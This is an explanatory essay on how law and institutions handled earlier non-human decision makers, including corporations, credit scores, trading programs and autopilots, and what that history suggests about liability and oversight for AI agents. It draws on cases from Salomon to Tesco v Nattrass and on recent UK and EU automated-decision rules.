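# How institutions absorbed earlier non-human decision makers, and what that suggests about advanced AI

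## What does it mean to let something other than a person decide?

A non-human decision maker is an organisation, model or machine whose output settles a matter without a person deciding that particular case. Such decision makers make many of the decisions that affect people's lives. When a company closes a factory, the law treats the closure as the company's act, not that of any one director. A credit score can settle whether someone gets a loan. Trading programs buy and sell shares faster than their owners can follow, and autopilots hold airliners on course for most of a flight. Courts, regulators and firms have been absorbing non-human decision makers for about four centuries, mostly by extending older rules about who is responsible for whose actions. The political theorist David Runciman has written a book comparing states and corporations with AI.

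The question is urgent in late 2026 because firms are giving AI agents (programs that choose and take actions toward a goal without a person approving each one) authority to act for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes banks blocking outside agents from customers' accounts because there is no agreed way to establish what the customer authorised or who is liable when an agent goes wrong. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned prospective investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the person or firm using it.

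### Decision rights, and why anyone gives them away

A decision right is the recognised authority to settle a matter so that others must act on the result. The term comes from economics. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define it as "the right to decide on and to take an action", and say that in modern societies the state's police powers ultimately back it. Such rights can be divided. In their example, a firm may let a machine operator run and maintain a machine but not sell it and keep the money. Similarly, a bank can let a clerk approve loans up to some limit without letting the clerk change it.

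Jensen and Meckling also explain why people hand over the right to make a decision. Good decisions need knowledge and authority in the same place, so an organisation can either pass the knowledge to whoever has the authority or give the authority to whoever has the knowledge. Giving away the authority makes more sense when the knowledge is slow or difficult to pass on. This explains trading programs well, since the opportunity to trade has gone by the time a person has read the prices. It explains credit scores less well, because a score condenses the records of a great many borrowers into one number, which a loan officer could easily read before making the decision. Lenders who let the score decide must have had other reasons too, such as speed, lower costs or uniform treatment.

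Whoever gives away the right to make a decision has to make sure that the new holder uses it properly. Firms do this with employees by measuring their performance and rewarding or punishing it. Bonuses and the threat of dismissal don't influence software, so any control on a scoring system or an autopilot has to work through the people who build, buy and supervise it. Corporations fall somewhere in between, because a court can fine a company but cannot jail it.

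Saying that a score "decides" is therefore shorthand. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues that an organisation's rules can give authority to a machine's output, although the machine does not hold authority as a person in a role does. Bank staff act on the score because the bank's rules require them to.

### Advice, default decisions and unreviewed decisions

Institutions hand over decisions to varying degrees. The easiest way to tell these degrees apart is to ask what happens if the person on duty does nothing.

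With *advice*, the machine's output affects no one until a person acts on it, and that person may ignore it. With a *default decision*, the machine's result stands unless a person overturns it, as when a fraud system blocks a payment until an analyst releases it. With an *unreviewed decision*, nobody is assigned to check the case.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from Britain's data protection regulator, gives examples of a system advising a person and a system making the decision itself. In the first, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker as often late, and a manager reviews the data and chooses to issue a warning. In the second, a bank's system decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and nobody looks at the case unless the customer challenges it. The regulator treats this as a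 decision without meaningful human involvement, because a complaint would bring in a person only after the result had taken effect. The guidance does not count it as a machine decision when a shop's till rejects a type of card that the owner chose not to accept, because the till is only applying the owner's decision.

The degrees of delegation are harder to separate in an office than on paper. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A machine can gain real authority while a person keeps formal authority. Suppose a loan officer has eighty files to clear by evening and must write a justification each time she departs from the score. Her handbook still describes the score as advice, but in practice it is the default. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative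 Science* (2026), human approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. Otherwise the approval risks becoming ceremonial, especially because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The person who signs may then be blamed for results she could not control.

Lawmakers have not settled where to draw the line either, and British law now uses two tests. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision about a person is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. For the intelligence services, the same Act sets a looser test: a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If a supervisor could intervene in a default decision but never does, the decision very likely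 counts as automated under the general test but not under the intelligence services' test, since the opportunity was there. Under the general test, the ICO wants every case to have a trained reviewer with discretion to change the outcome, and it does not accept spot checks.

### The four cases

Most of the evidence about how institutions cope comes from four cases in which they gave something other than a person the right to decide. Adoption was gradual in all four, so the dates are approximate.

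| Case | When | What moved | Who handed it over | Who answered before | Who answers since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations | Joint-stock companies from the 1600s; leading British ruling in 1897 | Power to own, contract and sue in one name | States, by charter and later by statute | The owners, personally | The company; owners can usually lose only what they put in |
| Credit scores | From the 1950s; in mortgages, mainly from the 1990s | The choice of who may borrow, and on what terms | Lenders | The lender, through its loan officers | The lender; in the EU since 2023, sometimes the scoring agency too |
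| Trading programs | Mainly from the 1980s | The timing, price and size of orders | Brokers, investment firms and exchanges | The trader and the firm | The firm that runs the program |
| Autopilots | From the 1910s; automatic landing on airliners from the 1960s | Control of course and height, later of landing | Airlines and aircraft makers, with regulators' approval | The captain and the airline | The captain and the airline, with the maker answerable for defects |

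Only the corporation brought a wholesale change in who is held responsible. The law made it a new party that could owe money and lose a lawsuit, and limited liability protected its owners from losing more than they had invested. In the other three cases, something other than a person took over the decision, but responsibility mostly stayed with the same people and firms, who now understood less about what they were responsible for.

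Corporations belong in the table, although one could object that people make every decision a company makes. *Law at the Speed of AI* emphasizes that a company has no body and that each of its acts passes through some human whom a court can reach. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) agrees that one can trace corporate decisions back to human agents and shareholders, but observes that companies also generate interests and identities of their own. Both points are true. The corporation fits the definition because a clerk who applies a company policy may be carrying out something that no living person ever weighed for the case in hand. Still, a company always acts through someone like this clerk, whereas a trading program has nobody in that position, so lessons from company law carry somewhat less weight for software.

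### The legal ideas

A *legal person* is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties of its own. Adult humans qualify, and so do companies, which own property, make contracts, and sue and are sued in their own names. The classic authority is *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a registered company is a separate person from its members. The ruling did not require anyone to believe that the company could think. In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert traces legal personhood back to Roman law and finds that it often spread because of practical needs of governance rather than any moral agency in the entity. No country has made an AI system a legal person. The Marshall Islands and the US state of Wyoming have come closest by legally recognising certain organisations run partly through software, but not the software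 itself.

An *agent* is someone who can create legal relations with third parties on behalf of another, the *principal*. The agent has actual authority if the principal granted it expressly or if it follows from the agent's position. The agent has ostensible authority if the principal led the third party to believe in it and the third party reasonably relied on that. A bank that seats someone at the manager's desk, for example, will struggle to disown a loan that person agrees to. The term "AI agent" doesn't carry this legal meaning, because software is not a legal person and cannot hold authority in this sense. Any authority it acts under comes from its user, and *Delegation Rights* (2026) finds it legally unsettled whether an account holder may use an automated agent to exercise rights she already has.

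*Attribution* rules determine whose act, knowledge or fault a decision counts as. A company cannot know or intend anything, so the law picks out people whose knowledge and acts count as the company's. When software makes a decision, judges must do the same with fewer people to choose from. Blycha and colleagues read *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore ruling on cryptocurrency trades, as binding a firm to its algorithm's actions whether or not any human foresaw the particular trades. A dissenting judge in the case called it a fiction to attribute the programmer's intention to the algorithm at the moment it acts.

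*Vicarious liability* makes an employer or principal responsible for wrongs done by those acting for it, even when it did nothing wrong itself. *Negligence* requires fault, so the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm.

The difference between these two matters a great deal when software replaces staff. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) summarises the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 statement by senior lawyers that carries weight with English courts but does not bind them. Since an AI system is not a legal person, nobody can be vicariously liable for what the system itself does, though an employer is still liable for an employee who wrongfully uses one. So if a firm replaces a careless clerk with a faulty program,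 an injured person loses one route to compensation and has to rely on a contract, a statute, or human carelessness in choosing, testing or using the program. The Taskforce thinks the law of negligence is flexible enough to handle such cases. It expects careless users to be liable for foreseeable harm, but sees more difficulty where a highly autonomous system does something hard to foresee or explain.

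### One loan application, three ways

A self-employed decorator asks a bank for a loan to replace her van. Her income is uneven, and three years ago she missed two payments while she was in hospital.

Suppose first that a loan officer decides. She sees the missed payments and asks about them, the decorator produces a letter from the hospital, and the officer may change her mind. If she still refuses and the bank is American, the decorator is entitled to reasons under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011), the US consumer finance regulator's version of a rule that goes back to the 1970s. The CFPB's official commentary requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered. The officer's refusal legally counts as the bank's, so the bank is liable if she turned the decorator down for being a woman. A court can make the officer testify, though she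 may not reveal her real reasons.

If the officer is now given a score with a recommendation to refuse, the decorator may notice no difference, and her hospital letter can still work if the officer is willing to depart from the score. The bank's reasons become harder to write, because under Regulation B it can't just reply that she missed the qualifying score and has to name the main factors behind it. It doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" and leave her to guess whether hers was too short. If the case reaches a court, the judge has to ask how far the officer relied on the score, a question that didn't arise before.

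In the last version the decorator applies online and is refused within seconds. She can't submit her hospital letter unless the law gives her a way to. Under the British Act the lender must tell her about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and give her access to a human who can intervene. The loan officer offered these things as a matter of course, but now the decorator must know that she has a right to them and exercise it. No bank employee misjudged her file, so any claim about fault shifts to the people who chose the model, tested it and set the cut-off.

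The hard case lies between these last two versions, and Europe's highest court considered one in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified only as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret and maintained that lenders made the actual decisions. EU law gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing, so the court had to determine who had made the decision.

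The judges held that producing the score was itself the decision. They relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". They also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not have the information.

According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, the credit score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' practice. The same number could therefore be advice at one bank and a decision at another. This is awkward for a credit agency, because its legal duties then depend on how its customers behave. Still, it is hard to see a better rule, because only the agency can tell the applicant what she needs to know.

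### When a safeguard counts as durable

A safeguard is a rule, device or practice that people adopt to keep a non-human decision maker within bounds, such as a duty to give reasons for refusal or access to a human reviewer. Here, a safeguard is *durable* if it is still in force, and still enforced, after 20 years and at least one crisis or change of government. The American duty to give reasons is old enough, and its text survived the 2008 financial crisis and a move in 2011 from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to the newly created CFPB. Enforcement needs a separate check, because a rule can remain law long after officials stop pursuing anyone under it.

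The test is rough. Twenty years is an arbitrary cutoff, and a good rule from 2015 fails the test in 2026 only because it is too new. Changes of government are so common that almost any old rule has survived one. Survival is also poor evidence that a rule works, since a weak rule provokes little opposition and may last for that reason.

Legislators can also change the rules on automated decisions. Until February 2026 British law, like EU law, prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, apart from a few exceptions. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new British regime as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The general ban lasted less than a decade, but the right to reach a human and contest the result remains in a new article of the same law, so whether the safeguard was lost depends on which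 of the two one considers it to be.

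## How did corporations gain the power to act, and what became of the early limits?

English law treated an ordinary partnership as nothing more than its members. Anyone who lent money to twelve partners had twelve debtors, a lawsuit had to name all of them, and the death of one ended the partnership. A corporation could borrow and be sued under a single name, and it continued when members died or sold their shares.

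English monarchs gave companies the power to act as a single legal body by granting them charters. Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, contrasts these chartered corporations with the ordinary joint-stock companies of Tudor England, whose investors pooled their money but remained something like partners in law. Elizabeth I, for example, chartered the Mines Royal, a mining company, in 1568 as "one body politic in itself incorporate". The East India Company combined the two forms, and its 1657 charter required a permanent fund of capital. Investors who wanted to leave then had to sell their shares to someone else, and their money stayed in the company. On Watson's reading, this also changed the directors' job, because they now had to look after the fund instead of following the shareholders' instructions.

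A corporation need not have every power a human has. The philosopher John Dewey argued in 1926 that legal personhood implies only the rights and duties that courts find a person to have, a view Eric Orts revives in *People and Persons* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. If Dewey was right, the legislators who create a corporation can choose which rights and duties to give it. For a long time, legislators granted corporations rights sparingly.

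### Charters with limits

After independence, American state legislatures took over the monarch's role in creating companies and passed a separate act for each one. Justice Louis Brandeis described what they allowed in his 1933 dissent in *Liggett v Lee*, a U.S. Supreme Court case about a Florida tax on chain stores. Legislators feared monopoly and the power of capital over workers. They also feared owners who never died and might accumulate property forever, as the medieval church had.

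Granting charters one at a time led to scandals and favoured applicants with friends in the legislature. New York's constitution of the early 1820s required two thirds of each house to approve a charter. Its 1846 constitution required legislators to rely on general laws, under which anyone who met the conditions could incorporate. They could still grant a special charter if a company's aims were unattainable under those laws. Other states followed.

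The general incorporation laws still reflected the old suspicion of corporations. New York's first, in 1811, covered makers of cloth, glass and certain metal goods, including anchors and nail rods, and capped a company's capital at $100,000. Six years later legislators added leather makers, with a cap of $60,000. Massachusetts at one point capped the capital of herring-breeding companies at $5,000. Most states also limited a corporation's life to 20, 30 or 50 years, restricted its debts, and required some or all of its directors or founders to live in the state. A corporation generally could not own shares in another. All these safeguards withheld power in advance, so they did not depend on anyone catching a company doing wrong.

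Britain moved to registration in three steps. An Act of 1844 let companies incorporate by registering, but left their members liable for company debts. In 1855 Parliament offered limited liability to companies with at least 25 members. In 1856 it let any seven people form a limited company by signing and registering a memorandum of association, a founding document that stated the company's name, purpose and capital. After that, incorporation was nearly automatic. A registrar checked the paperwork, and no one had to judge whether a particular company ought to exist.

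### Salomon and the one-man company

Aron Salomon had made boots in Whitechapel for over thirty years, and his sons pressed him for a share of the business. In 1892 he sold it to a new company whose seven members were himself, his wife, a daughter and four sons. He held 20,001 shares and the others held one each. The price was over £39,000, which Lord Macnaghten later attributed to "the sanguine expectations of a fond owner". After paying for his shares and clearing the old firm's debts, Salomon had about £1,000 in cash and £10,000 in debentures. These were loans secured on the company's assets, so their holder would be repaid before ordinary suppliers.

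Strikes and lost contracts soon ruined the company. Salomon tried to save it by borrowing £5,000 against his debentures from Edmund Broderip and lending the money to the business. When the interest went unpaid, Broderip sued. Paying him off would leave about £1,055, which Salomon claimed as owner of the debentures. The unsecured creditors, who were owed £7,733, stood to get nothing.

The company's liquidator tried to make Salomon personally liable for its debts. The trial judge, Vaughan Williams, agreed, holding that the company was Salomon under another name and had acted as his agent. The Court of Appeal reached the same result by treating the company as his trustee. Its judges called the arrangement a "mere scheme" to trade with limited liability, contrary to the intent of the Companies Act 1862. One of them thought Parliament had wanted seven independent members, not a sole trader and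 his puppets.

Salomon, by then suing as a pauper, won in the House of Lords in November 1896. The case, *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*, is usually dated 1897, from the law reports. Lord Halsbury found the agency theory self-contradictory, because if the company existed, the business belonged to it and not to Salomon, and if it didn't exist, there was no company to act as his agent. Lord Herschell pointed out that the appeal judges' reasoning would also apply to every partnership that had become a company, and would leave the former partners with the unlimited liability they had incorporated to escape. The Act required seven members with at least one share each but did not require them to be independent of one another. Herschell allowed that Parliament might never have imagined such a company, but said that "we have to interpret the law, not to make it".

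The Lords' reasoning was weakest in its assumptions about creditors. Lord Watson held that the suppliers could have protected themselves by reading the public register, though he accepted that creditors never think of looking at it. Lord Macnaghten was more uneasy. He called it "a great scandal" that debenture holders could take everything in a liquidation, and wanted trade creditors to have some priority. A British law reserving part of those assets for unsecured creditors took effect only in 2003. Parliament also dropped the seven-member minimum, and since 1992 a private company has needed only one member.

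### Acts beyond the stated purpose

After *Salomon* a company was plainly separate from its owners, but it still had to keep to its stated purpose. The courts treated any act outside that purpose as *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers", and therefore void.

The leading case was *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (1875). The company's memorandum gave its main business as making, selling and hiring out railway carriages. Its managers agreed to finance a railway that Riche and his brother were to build in Belgium, and later backed out. When Riche sued, the company argued that its own contract was void. The intermediate court split evenly, with Mr Justice Blackburn reasoning that a corporation could make any contract unless Parliament had clearly taken that power away. The House of Lords held instead that under the 1862 Act a company had no power to act outside its memorandum,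 even with the unanimous consent of its shareholders.

The doctrine was supposed to protect shareholders and creditors, who had put up money for carriages, not Belgian railways. In *Ashbury*, though, the company used the limit to escape a bargain it no longer wanted. Because the court enforced the limit by voiding the contract, Riche bore the loss. A shop that sold goods to an AI agent would be in the same position if courts voided every purchase that exceeded the agent's instructions.

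Company lawyers got around the doctrine while it was still law. They drafted memoranda that listed every business they could think of, and added a clause under which each item was to be read as a separate purpose. In *Cotman v Brougham* (1918) the Lords reluctantly upheld such a clause in the memorandum of a rubber company that had underwritten shares in an oil company. Lord Wrenbury complained that these documents buried a company's real object under a mass of words. The memorandum no longer worked as a warning to outsiders, and the founders who wrote it had every reason to make it broad.

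A company's objects once limited its power to act. In 1972 Parliament started protecting outsiders who dealt with companies in good faith. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its own articles restrict them, and breaching those restrictions no longer undoes a contract with an outsider. Directors who ignore the restrictions can still be liable to the company.

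### The competition for charters

American corporations could escape the early limits more simply, by choosing which state's law governed them. An 1892 New Jersey law let companies incorporate there and do all their business elsewhere. The state had begun letting corporations hold shares in other corporations in 1888, and it made that power unconditional in 1893. This made possible the holding company, which exists to control other companies, and gave the industrial combinations of the period a convenient legal form.

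New York removed its capital ceiling in 1890, after companies had started leaving. Two years later its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, explaining that the company would otherwise incorporate in New Jersey. Companies kept leaving. Brandeis counted 1,336 new corporations in New Jersey in the first seven months of 1899, with authorised capital of over $2 billion. All seven of the largest trusts in 1904 were New Jersey companies. Agents marketed charters, and one firm's pamphlet promoting Maine promised that the state's tax required no inquiry into "the intimate affairs of the corporation".

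These are some of the ceilings Brandeis collected. Several applied only to certain kinds of company.

| State | Early ceiling | Last ceiling | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $100,000 (1811) | $5 million | 1890 |
| Massachusetts, manufacturers | $200,000 (1851) | $1 million | 1899 |
| Maine | $50,000 (1862) | $10 million | 1901 |
| Pennsylvania | $500,000 (1863) | $1 million; $5 million for iron and steel | 1905 |
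| Michigan | $100,000 (1846) | $50 million | 1921 |
| Missouri | $10 million (before 1907) | $50 million | 1927 |

Brandeis argued that the big industrial states gave up their limits because companies could incorporate elsewhere and because the states wanted the revenue, not because they had decided the limits were bad. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," he wrote. New York's record supports him, since its governor gave the reason openly. But competition can't explain everything in the table. New York and Massachusetts had both raised their ceilings several times before New Jersey changed its law, presumably because factories and railways needed more money. Competition better explains why states abolished ceilings altogether.

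New York had kept some kind of ceiling for 79 years, through several financial panics. In 1880, the ceiling would have passed a twenty-year test of durability.

Delaware copied New Jersey's approach in 1899. In 1913 New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, signed strict antitrust laws. Companies moved to Delaware and did not return when New Jersey later relaxed them. About two thirds of the largest American companies are now Delaware corporations. States still compete for companies. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package, and in March 2025 Delaware's legislators made it harder for shareholders to sue over deals with a controlling shareholder.

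Many scholars of corporate law think this competition improved the law. In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary called it a "race for the bottom", with states competing to please managers at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose managers chose a state with bad laws. The company would then find capital more expensive, and a rival could buy it cheaply and replace the managers. States that wanted charters would therefore have to offer laws that investors liked. Roberta Romano later added that companies can trust Delaware to keep its law up to date because it depends so heavily on charter fees, and that its experienced judges make outcomes more predictable.

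The evidence is mixed. Robert Daines found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996. Guhan Subramanian later found that from 1991 the advantage held only for small companies, and that it disappeared after 1996. Winter's argument also covers only people who can refuse to buy the shares. Brandeis worried mostly about independent shopkeepers, workers and small towns, whose losses don't lower a company's share price unless someone makes the company pay for them. Both men could be right if competition produced good law for investors and removed protections for everyone else.

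### Constitutional rights

A state that wanted to restore its limits on corporations also had to comply with the US Constitution. Lawyers often cite *Santa Clara County v Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) as the case that made corporations constitutional persons. California let individuals deduct mortgages from the taxable value of their property but denied railroads the deduction. The railroad argued that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which was adopted after the Civil War and guarantees every person the equal protection of the laws.

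The Court never ruled on that argument. Before the hearing, Chief Justice Morrison Waite told the lawyers that the justices did not want to hear argument on whether the clause covered corporations, because they all thought it did. He gave no reasons, and his remark survives because the court reporter put it in the headnote, a summary with no legal force. The written opinion decided for the railroad only because state officials had wrongly included fences in the valuation. Two years later, in *Pembina v Pennsylvania*, the Court said in an opinion that corporations are persons under the clause, and later judges treated the matter as settled.

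Brandeis accepted this too. In *Liggett*, he argued that doing business in corporate form is a privilege, so Florida could charge corporations extra for it. The majority let the state tax chains more heavily as they added stores, but used the equal protection clause to strike down a higher rate for chains with stores in more than one county. Two other justices would have upheld the whole tax but declined to judge Brandeis's broader theory, which the lawyers in the case had not argued.

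Several states are now trying something close to it. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that corporations have a free-speech right to spend money on elections independently of candidates. In May 2026, Hawaii's governor signed a law that redefines corporations so that they cannot spend on elections from July 2027, according to Kelleher's *New Hawaii law targets corporate influence in politics after Citizens United ruling* (2026). A draft of the bill, the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026), called the creation of a corporation "a privilege granted by the State, not a natural right". Montana voters approved a similar measure in November with roughly 65% support, according to Political Wire's *Montana Tests a Novel Way Around Citizens United* (2026).

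The Hawaii and Montana measures take the power to spend out of the incorporation statutes rather than restrict political activity directly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Political Dark Money Limits Clear Hurdles in Hawaii, Montana*. Opponents see no real difference. A Hawaii think tank sued in June, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment (Bloomberg Law, *Hawaii Corporate Political Donation Ban Draws Challenge*, 2026). If the states win, they will recover some of the control that legislators had in the early nineteenth century. They would still have to enforce the limit on companies chartered elsewhere, which New York failed to do in the 1890s.

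### Owners without control

With the state's limits gone, shareholders remained as a check on what a company did. Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that this check was failing too. They studied who could choose the boards of the 200 largest American corporations outside banking. In 44% of them, holding 58% of the group's wealth, no shareholder or group of shareholders owned enough stock to choose the board, and the managers were in control. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned well under 1% of it.

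Shareholders lost control to managers through ordinary voting. A small shareholder can attend the annual meeting, where her votes make no difference, or sign a proxy form that lets someone else vote for her. Management sends out the forms and picks the people named on them. Directors therefore choose their own successors, although shareholders still formally elect them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the owners kept formal authority while the managers had real authority.

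Brandeis used this argument in his dissent. He wrote that separating ownership from control had removed many of the checks on the misuse of wealth, and that a few hundred people dominated the 200 corporations. He thought state legislatures had created a "Frankenstein monster". Ownership has changed since then, and large investment funds now hold big stakes in most listed companies and sometimes vote against managers. The argument never applied well to family firms or companies with a dominant founder.

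Watson dates the separation much earlier, to the East India Company's permanent fund, and thinks it helps explain why companies grew so rich. She concludes that replacing directors with AI would be an incremental change, since boards already serve the fund rather than any human being. That conclusion seems too quick, because a human director can refuse to support a decision or resign over it, and can sometimes be prosecuted and imprisoned.

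## Who answers when a corporation does wrong?

A company can owe money without having a state of mind. Holding it guilty of a crime is harder, because most serious offences require a guilty state of mind and a company has no mind. It also has no body to put in prison. Blackstone, whose eighteenth-century commentaries were the standard account of English law, wrote that a corporation could not commit treason, felony or any other crime, though its members could. American politicians still thought so in the 1880s. John Reagan, the congressman behind the first federal law on railroads, liked to say that "corporations have no bodies to kick and no souls to be damned", and he wanted to prosecute their executives and agents instead.

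Judges had made some exceptions by then, punishing public bodies for neglecting roads and canals, because a prosecutor only had to show that nobody had done the work. Corporations still could not be convicted of crimes that required intent.

### Rebates on sugar

Reagan's law of 1887 made it a crime for railroad staff to give favoured customers secret discounts, and an 1889 amendment let courts imprison them for it. *No Bodies to Kick or Souls to Damn* (Grasso 2020) traces managers' campaign against imprisonment through the annual reports of the railroad regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. Throughout the 1890s, managers told the commissioners that they would not inform on friends at rival railroads who might go to jail, but would gladly do so if the rival company merely paid a fine. The commission rejected the idea in 1890 but endorsed it in 1899. The Elkins Act of 1903 then made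 railroads criminally liable for secret discounts given by their agents and dropped imprisonment.

Grasso suspects that the managers mainly wanted to protect one another, but the commission's chairman backed them because he wanted a law he could enforce. Either way, Congress introduced punishment for companies partly as a substitute for punishing individuals.

The New York Central railroad soon tested the Act. Its published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per hundred pounds, but its traffic managers privately agreed on 18 cents for one Detroit dealer, who might otherwise have shipped by water. The railroad collected the full rate and later refunded the difference through a manager in Buffalo. A jury convicted both the company and its assistant traffic manager. The court fined him $6,000 and the company $108,000.

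The railroad appealed, arguing that no board could lawfully authorise a crime, so the crime could not be the company's, and that the fine would fall on innocent shareholders. The US Supreme Court rejected this in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). Companies were already vicariously liable for civil wrongs by their staff, even those committed against orders. The Court went "only a step farther" and attributed to the company the acts, knowledge and purposes of the managers it had authorised to set rates. Its reasons were practical. The ban on rebates had failed while only individuals faced punishment, and companies handled nearly all interstate trade. The Court said less about the shareholders, observing only that the company had profited.

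Federal courts now apply this rule to crimes generally. A company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if company policy forbade it. In *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz* (2010), the legal scholar John Hasnas argues that this is a serious mistake because convicting one party for another's crime contradicts the ethics of Anglo-American criminal law. The objection is most persuasive when a junior employee has ignored clear instructions. It is weaker in the sugar case, where the people who broke the law were the ones the company had chosen to set its prices.

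The rule also requires a guilty employee. If a pricing program grants an illegal discount that nobody at the firm knew about or intended, a court has no guilty mind to attribute to the company.

### A packet of washing powder

British judges attributed much less to corporations. In September 1969 a pensioner named Thomas Coane went to a Tesco supermarket in Northwich to buy washing powder advertised in the window at 2s 11d. The cheap packets had run out the evening before, and an assistant had refilled the shelf with ordinary ones at 3s 11d without telling the manager. That morning the manager had written "All special offers O.K." in his record book without checking the shelf. Coane paid the full price and complained to an inspector.

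Advertising a misleading price was a crime even without intent, but a firm had a defence if it had taken all reasonable precautions and the fault lay with "another person". Tesco blamed the manager, but the magistrates convicted the company because they held that its manager could not count as "another person".

The House of Lords acquitted Tesco in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). Lord Reid held that the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers "speak and act as the company", whereas shop managers take orders. A branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director stood between the manager of the Northwich shop and Tesco's board, and the board had not delegated any of its own functions to the shop. Reid saw no point in punishing an employer who had done everything possible, though he warned magistrates not to mistake a "paper scheme" for diligence.

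Six weeks later the MP Charles Fletcher-Cooke protested in Parliament that nobody had expected a large firm to "escape simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). The minister declined to act.

The acquittal is easy to defend on its facts, because Tesco had trained and supervised its manager. But when prosecutors had to prove a guilty mind, they needed a culpable person at the very top, the company's "directing mind and will". A company without one went free, however badly it had run its business.

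### The open bow doors

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer responsible for checking them had left while they were still open, and the captain could not see them from the bridge. Captains had asked the company for a warning light, but managers ashore had dismissed the request. The judge who led the public inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" at every level of the company.

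Prosecutors charged the operator, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven individuals with manslaughter. In 1990 Mr Justice Turner accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, which had been in doubt, but he later told the jury to acquit P&O. The company could be guilty only if someone senior enough to count as the company was personally guilty of manslaughter, and the evidence did not show that anyone was. Turner refused to combine the failings of several people to establish the company's guilt. Prosecutors dropped the rest of the case.

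Four years later a jury did convict a company of manslaughter, after four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The firm ran a small activity centre and its managing director was closely involved in the work, so his gross negligence counted as the company's. A firm was safer from conviction the more people it divided responsibility among. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes the same imbalance in economic crime in *Corporate criminal liability*, a summary of its work.

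The prosecution of Barclays over money it raised from Qatar during the 2008 financial crisis is an extreme example. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the court held in 2018 that on those facts even the chief executive and the finance chief were not the bank's directing mind, because the board had kept the final say over the deals.

### Widening the British rule

Parliament first changed the rules for deaths, in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. A company is guilty under the Act if the way its activities are managed or organised causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in that breach. Prosecutors no longer have to identify one guilty person. Even so, most of the firms convicted in the Act's first decade were small, perhaps because senior managers' part in a breach is still easiest to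 prove when there are few of them.

In 2010 Parliament took a different approach to bribery. It made a company guilty if someone acting for it paid a bribe on its behalf, unless the company could show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offence for helping others evade tax followed in 2017, and one for fraud has been in force since September 2025. The fraud offence covers only large organisations, and the law firm McDermott describes reasonable prevention procedures as a full defence.

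The directing-mind rule itself changed in 2023, when companies became liable for economic crimes by their senior managers. In June 2026 section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act extended this to every crime. A senior manager, under a definition taken from the 2007 Act, is someone with a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in making decisions about them. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) presents the measure as fairer to small firms, whose one or two directors had always been easy to identify. Barclays' chief executive would now clearly qualify as a senior manager, but the manager of one Tesco shop among hundreds almost certainly would not.

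| Rule | Crimes covered | Whose conduct counts | Are good procedures a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, since 1909 | Federal crimes generally | Any employee or agent acting within the job and partly to benefit the company | No, though they can reduce the fine |
| UK directing-mind rule | Crimes needing a guilty mind | The board and a few top officers | Not as such |
| UK Act of 2007 | Manslaughter | Senior management as a group | No, but they help show that a breach was not gross |
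| UK failure-to-prevent offences | Bribery, helping tax evasion, fraud | Anyone acting for the company | Yes |
| UK section 250, since June 2026 | All | Any senior manager acting within real or apparent authority | No |

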